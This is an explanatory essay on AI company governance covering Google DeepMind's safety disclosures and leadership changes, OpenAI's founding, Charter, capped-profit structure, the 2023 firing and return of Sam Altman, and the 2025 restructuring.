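Google has a mixed record on publishing safety information. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that summarises a model's limitations and safety performance. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break a promise Google had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

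The companies also promised to explain whether and how outsiders help assess their models. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for testing, but when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google replied with a statement that did not answer the question.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published by early May, says that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, says the model's release violated those commitments.

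The pledge as Fortune quoted it sets no deadline, so Google can argue that it met the literal terms. The campaigners have the better case on the pledge's purpose, because people could already use the model and calling it a preview did not make it any safer. Google also decided when the preview would end, and therefore when its report was due. The commitments are voluntary, so publicity was the critics' only remedy.

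Google has since done better, publishing its safety evaluation of Gemini 3 with the launch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on October 13, sets out the company's approach for that model. The safety report from the same month covers independent outside testing for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The criticism of 2025 may have helped, though publishing a report on time is a far smaller sacrifice than holding back a product.

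### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, in charge of Gemini and frontier research. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

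Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis put his full attention on "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for "the big picture". He had already turned to policy outside Google, calling in July for an AI standards body (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026).

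Journalists put more weight on Google's troubles. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, that Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI, and that Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also mentioned resignations over a Pentagon contract. Chief scientist Jeff Dean announced his departure the same day, but Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected.

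Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind employees and one former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding abilities, so the delays are not evidence that safety reviewers held the model back. They also thought the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied that power was moving from London to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Neither the two memos nor Nolan's reporting describes a dispute over safety between Hassabis and Pichai.

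The change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. According to Reuters, Pichai had made him Google's chief AI architect in 2025, and he reported directly to Pichai in that role while still reporting to Hassabis as the laboratory's technology chief.

Hassabis is not known to have kept any formal authority over releases. Both memos describe him as an adviser to the laboratory's leaders, and neither mentions a vote, a veto or a board for him to chair. He may still have plenty of influence, since Pichai praised him warmly and will work with him on AGI strategy. But as an adviser he would have to persuade someone else to delay a launch, which a chief executive can order.

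Dean left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research, with Alphabet as a founding investor. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company allows decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Google had refused DeepMind's founders similar freedom, but Dean was offering Alphabet a stake in a new company.

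In early September, Google also moved a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported worries inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The new department's job includes persuading governments to see Google's products favourably, which makes it awkward for the team to report that one of them is dangerous. However, distance from the people trying to ship Gemini could in principle make it easier for the team to object.

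## What did OpenAI's nonprofit, charter and profit cap promise?

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had to ask Google for every safeguard they wanted, OpenAI's founders had no owner and could write their own rules. They set up a nonprofit in December 2015 and published a Charter in 2018 that put humanity's interests first. In 2019, when they began taking investors' money, they capped investors' returns.

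### A nonprofit to rival Google

In an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get start-up-like pay. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit and is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

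In June Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology, and the five would decide what was "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious. To limit conflicts of interest, Altman wrote that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, and he proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it. By 2019, Altman was both OpenAI's chief executive and a director, and its staff could earn a share of its profits.

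In November, Altman planned a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". It is unclear whether that wording reached the final bylaws. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

Both men feared Google, and Musk feared DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". There is no sign in the released emails that he knew DeepMind's founders were themselves trying to get AGI out of a single corporation's control.

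OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, with the goal of developing AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In that version, the founders wanted AI to be shared as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible".

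The announcement mentioned $1 billion in commitments. Musk had pushed for that figure instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In the end Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and the other donors together gave it over $90 million, according to an OpenAI blog post that Fortune (2024) summarised. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, estimated that DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 alone were around $250 million, excluding computing.

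### Who would control a for-profit company?

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota and needed far more computing than they had expected. Sutskever told Musk in July that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. That month Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company, and eventually a government project. On August 11 the program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for the next step.

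They negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, texted Brockman that Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. In an email on September 13, Musk proposed a board on which his class of investors would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes.

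Under Musk's proposal, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped it from growing. His control would have been temporary only if he wanted it to be. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). By Altman's account, when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

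Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted anyway. In the September 20 email warning Musk that he could become the dictator they all feared, they admitted that they had not pushed on control because they expected a financial return in two or three years and thought their equity was "good enough, so why worry?" OpenAI had no outside shareholders yet, but the prospect of owning shares had already made two safety-minded founders careless about who would control AGI.

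Musk answered within ten minutes that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

The founders then considered selling a cryptocurrency, but the idea worried some of the safety team and Musk rejected it. At the end of January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He favoured Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's profits as funding. The team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk resigned in February.

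OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the chief executive's job, and left when he did not get them. Its lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had cut off donations of $5 million a quarter in the middle of the talks, and that nobody had promised him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman said the founders felt no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

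Musk told the jury that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He acknowledged supporting a for-profit arm. He objected that Altman and Brockman let it overshadow the charity and enrich them, which he called "stealing the charity" (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk's side also had Brockman's journal, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

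The emails back OpenAI's account of what Musk wanted in 2017, but they also lend Musk some support. Two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not go off and do something else. Within eighteen months they had a for-profit company, though the nonprofit controlled it. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that it state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise.

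The quarrel also showed that a nonprofit can depend as heavily on its largest donor as a company does on its shareholders. Musk was able to stop his funding while he bargained over the board.

### The Charter, clause by clause

A few weeks before Musk left, Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He argued that to keep it, they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, accept a fiduciary duty to humanity, and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman seems to have meant this, but he was also describing an advantage in recruiting and lobbying. Much of it reappeared in the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, after Musk had seen a draft and replied "Sounds fine".

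The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

In the first principle, on who benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need a lot of money, but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could interfere with benefiting everyone.

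That was close to the directors' actual legal position, since they owed their duty to a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity. But humanity can't sue, so it was up to the directors themselves and the attorneys general to enforce the duty. A court would also have had difficulty applying terms as vague as "unduly".

The second principle, long-term safety, committed OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. This principle also includes the stop-and-assist clause.

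Under the third principle, technical leadership, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This was the only principle investors would have wanted anyway. It also gave OpenAI a safety argument for nearly any commercial decision that kept it ahead.

Under the last principle, cooperation, OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide "public goods". At the time that meant publishing most of its research, though OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The founders had long been less committed to openness than the company's name implied. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI advanced, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's email added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time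 being because it helped with recruitment.

### Stop and assist

The founders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So they promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

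Of all OpenAI's promises, this one would require the greatest sacrifice. To keep it, OpenAI would have to stop competing when winning seemed most valuable, and hand its researchers and computers to a rival. Such a promise could also be useful before anyone invoked it. If a leading laboratory believed its closest competitor would join it, it could slow down and test its system properly without fear of being overtaken.

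But OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chances while knowing little about the rival's unreleased work, and it would have a strong incentive to put them just under 50%. It would also have to decide whether the rival shared its values. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, and several of OpenAI's founders were unlikely to consider it value-aligned, since they had just been writing to each other about the danger of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. The clause itself gave some basis for their suspicion, because if everyone stopped competing and joined the leader, one project would end up controlling AGI, which is what OpenAI was founded to prevent.

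The clause is also weakest in a close race. Suppose OpenAI's directors think that OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival passes the typical threshold, but it is not clearly going to build AGI "before we do", so OpenAI can keep competing. Two well-matched laboratories could each reason this way until one of them builds AGI. The Charter also does not explain what it means to stop competing. OpenAI might stop training new models but keep selling the ones it has, or it might close ChatGPT. Antitrust law could be another obstacle, since rivals generally may not agree to stop competing.

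OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles without mentioning it. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

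That goes further than Altman did, since leaving a promise out of a new document does not cancel it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general over its 2025 restructuring also require its new company to adopt the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. The group asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it still stood by stop-and-assist and to explain how it would work. The attorneys general may be able to object if OpenAI abandons the Charter, but they would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had misjudged a competitor's chances.

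### A company that the nonprofit controlled

In December 2018 Musk wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment, and moved most of its staff of about 100 into it.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Investors could therefore own most of the potential profit without having a vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Everyone who joined signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

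OpenAI highlighted this in large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork. Its web page on the structure later advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the board could also "cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI applied stop-and-assist to its investors too, announcing that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if that reduced or eliminated their payouts.

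These agreements gave the Charter more legal weight than it had in 2018, mainly by protecting the board from investors. Investors had signed away the right to put profit first, so they would have had trouble suing if the board refused to release a profitable model. The agreements gave the public no new way to stop the board from releasing a dangerous one.

OpenAI also set rules to limit conflicts of interest on its board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors in March 2019. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, explicitly including decisions about payouts.

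The rule was sensible, but it covered only financial stakes in OpenAI. Altman said in 2022 that he had never held equity in the company, so under the announcement's wording he could vote on such conflicts even though he ran it. The rule also didn't cover a director who had business elsewhere that depended on OpenAI, or who wanted to be the person who built AGI. And it applied only if somebody first decided that a decision involved a conflict.

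OpenAI tried to keep AGI out of commercial hands. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a particular technology and would refuse licences that went against its mission. Like DeepMind's agreement with Google, the arrangement depended on what counted as AGI. The Charter at least defined AGI, but people could argue for years about whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

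OpenAI's directors had the power to put safety ahead of anyone's financial interests. They first tried to overrule the staff and investors in November 2023, when they fired Altman.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit.

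An investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit gets anything above that, so it would receive $4 billion from a stake that returned $5 billion and nothing from a stake that returned $900 million. Apart from its right to everything above the caps, the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting cited in an earlier update from Not For Private Gain.

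Investors therefore had the usual reason to want faster growth and quicker releases until their returns reached the cap, after which they had nothing more to gain. The cap was a promise about who would receive the profits if OpenAI made an enormous fortune, and it did little to restrain the company if it was very successful but investors' returns stayed below the cap.

TechCrunch made this criticism on the day of the announcement, reporting concern that the structure was limited "in name only". It argued that a cap of 10 or 20 times would still have allowed huge returns without making profits practically unlimited. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) likewise compared the 100-times cap with the returns of early start-up investing. In March 2018, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was working on a deal with a lower cap, of 50 times, in which four or five large corporations could invest.

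OpenAI argued that a cap of 100 times their investment matched the risk its first backers were taking, and that if it succeeded it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed them. It was imagining a world where AGI does much of the economy's work. A company whose yearly profit was 1% of world output, which is above $100 trillion, could repay $10 billion of investment 100 times over in one year. After that, the nonprofit would collect what would otherwise have gone to those investors. Without a cap, the shareholders of such a company might end up owning a large share of the world's wealth, and OpenAI's cap would have been one of the few contracts written to prevent that.

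This is a good reason to have a cap, but it does little to justify setting it at 100 times the investment. A cap of 20 times would have protected the public in the same extreme case and in many milder ones. The best argument for the higher number is that OpenAI might not have raised the money with a lower cap, which is hard to check from outside.

OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps as the risk fell. It is unclear whether they did. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would instead let the 100-times cap rise. Musk claimed in court that Microsoft's $10 billion investment that year had made OpenAI remove the caps altogether. But Not For Private Gain, which is unlikely to be biased in OpenAI's favor, attributes their removal to the 2025 restructuring.

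By then investors seemed more likely to reach the cap. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company in the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Without dilution from shares issued later, anyone who had invested at a valuation of $5 billion or less would have reached 100 times their money. The restructuring ended the nonprofit's claim to any returns above the cap.

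## Why did OpenAI's board fail to keep Sam Altman out?

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman as chief executive. They did not need anyone's permission, because the structure OpenAI set up in 2019 gave investors and staff no vote. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

### Four votes out of six

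Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes a board of three employees and three independent directors. The employees were Altman; Brockman, the chairman and president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner directed strategy at a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology and McCauley had a part-time post at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. None of the independent directors held shares in OpenAI.

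Toner had the closest links to AI safety. She had worked with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field's research. OpenAI's lawyers later asked Sutskever about this under oath, and about the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the foundation, to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei.

The board had always had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but for a long time it lacked the votes. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman, and that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left in 2023, shrinking the board from nine members to six. That lowered the majority from five votes to four, and Sutskever and the three independent directors together had four.

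### From Friday to Tuesday

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. In Friday's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

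That weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever, who is the source for this account, did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, and these talks are the closest it is known to have come to doing so.

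By Sunday the directors were negotiating over Altman's return. They then announced that they stood by his dismissal and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. According to Toner, Murati had told them she would not serve unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal.

On Monday Microsoft said it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after the dismissal he had voted for.

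The employees also had money at stake. The share sale that eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion was still pending, and few investors would have paid that much for a company whose researchers had left. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director.

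### What the directors objected to

People have explained Altman's dismissal as a dispute over safety, his honesty, or personalities. The evidence about honesty is the most detailed. Toner testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley told the jury by video that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

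*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists some of the incidents. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

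The board was also poorly informed about OpenAI's most important product. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had no such tie.

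None of these directors is known to have argued that a particular model was too dangerous to release. In December 2023 Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Yet two of the incidents concerned safety approvals. Part-time directors can't test models themselves, so they depend on the chief executive to tell them which checks a model has passed. If they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a Reuters story carried by 97.9 WEVE.

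The most serious safety allegation against Altman is also one of the least settled. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for its safety board to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had repeated the story to the directors in 2023 but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

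Personal conflict also played a part. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She described her concerns as "completely management related". Sutskever complained that Altman had given him and Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Scott thought one of the issues was how OpenAI divided its staff and chips between research and products.

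In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. A few weeks later, they both voted to remove Altman. Such rivalry may explain the timing of Altman's removal, but it does less to explain why D'Angelo and McCauley voted the same way, or why people who disliked one another made the same complaint about him.

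Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury based its verdict only on timing, so it did not settle who was right.

### How good was the evidence?

The trial showed that much of the case against Altman came from Murati. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from her. Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people they concerned. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

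In 2025, Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees, which might have made him kinder to the company. But he did not withdraw his accusation against Altman, and Toner's and McCauley's complaints rested partly on what Altman had told the board directly.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI between December 2023 and March 2024, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and found that worries about safety, security, money or the speed of OpenAI's work had not prompted it. It considered the board's public statement accurate and found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors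 had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

The review that OpenAI has used to defend Altman supported the old board on the main legal question and accepted that the directors had given their real reason for removing him. Its finding that his conduct did not mandate removal doesn't show that the board was wrong to remove him, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

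A weakness of the review was that Altman had proposed the directors who ordered it. WilmerHale reported to a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, whom Altman had suggested for the board while negotiating his return. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Toner and McCauley responded to the review with a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

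### What the board did not control

Through the nonprofit, the directors controlled the company's contracts, code and name, but they could not make its researchers stay. Microsoft supplied the computing and most of the money, and its job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. The offer meant that hundreds of people could keep working together under Altman, on the same servers, instead of looking for jobs separately or waiting for him to raise money for a new company. Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

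The offer also took away the board's last resort, which was to let the company be destroyed. OpenAI's executives told the directors that this would happen unless Altman came back, and that it would go against the company's mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the Charter, since the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to the company's survival. An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that she would breach her fiduciary duty unless she resigned immediately, but his argument was weak for the same reason.

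But destroying OpenAI would no longer have stopped its work. Altman and most of the staff would have carried on inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them and no cap on profits, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

The directors also needed people to believe them, but they explained very little. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Meanwhile, McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

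Murati might have changed this, because she had supplied much of the evidence and was now chief executive. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner's account conveniently shifts some of the blame from the board to Murati. Still, the directors had made Murati Altman's successor without making sure that she would defend his dismissal.

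### Could better directors have won?

Another view is that OpenAI's structure worked but the directors used it badly. It let four people with no controlling shareholder behind them remove Altman overnight. No investor could veto the decision, and the directors reversed it in a negotiation, without a court order. Nadella called their conduct "amateur city", and Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". The directors could have questioned the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo, hired a law firm before the dismissal instead of leaving that to their successors, and published the incidents that worried them.

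Some of that would have been difficult. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". News of an inquiry that interviewed a dozen executives would probably have reached Altman within days, and he could have used the time to rally the staff or seek new directors. Warning Microsoft would have carried a similar risk. But the directors could have prepared their public case in secret, and it is hard to excuse their publishing so little of it over four days in which they were losing.

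A better-prepared board might well have kept Altman out. Some employees would have hesitated to sign the letter if Murati had confirmed the accusations, and Nadella might have waited for an investigation. But the staff would still have wanted their share sale, and Microsoft would still have had an investment to protect. Boards of ordinary companies also bungle dismissals, but they usually have large shareholders who chose them and can back them with money. By design, OpenAI's directors had no such backers, so they had very little room for mistakes.

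### The new board

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The old directors gained something from the deal, since Altman and Brockman lost their seats. Altman texted Microsoft's executives that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this".

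Those texts, which GeekWire described after the trial made the names public, also show Microsoft's influence. Nadella acknowledged objecting to two possible directors because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of them had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

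Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

Formally, the nonprofit's directors still controlled the company, chose their own successors and could fire the chief executive without asking investors. The board now had seven members, including Altman, so dismissing him would again take four votes.

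## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring take away, and what was kept?

In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan. Under the restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit can still choose the company's directors and halt an unsafe release. But it no longer manages the business directly, and it gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps and its special rights over AGI.

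### The plan of December 2024

News of OpenAI's restructuring plan broke in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October. On December 27, OpenAI (2024) announced that it meant to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares in this company and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but the announcement gave it no role in AI safety.

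OpenAI justified the restructuring mostly by its need to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, and five years later major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fortune (2024) noted that the existing terms excluded investors from any returns on AGI itself, and that this exclusion and the limits on their other returns would probably be removed.

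OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing it. OpenAI had intended this in 2019, when it put the Charter ahead of investors' returns.

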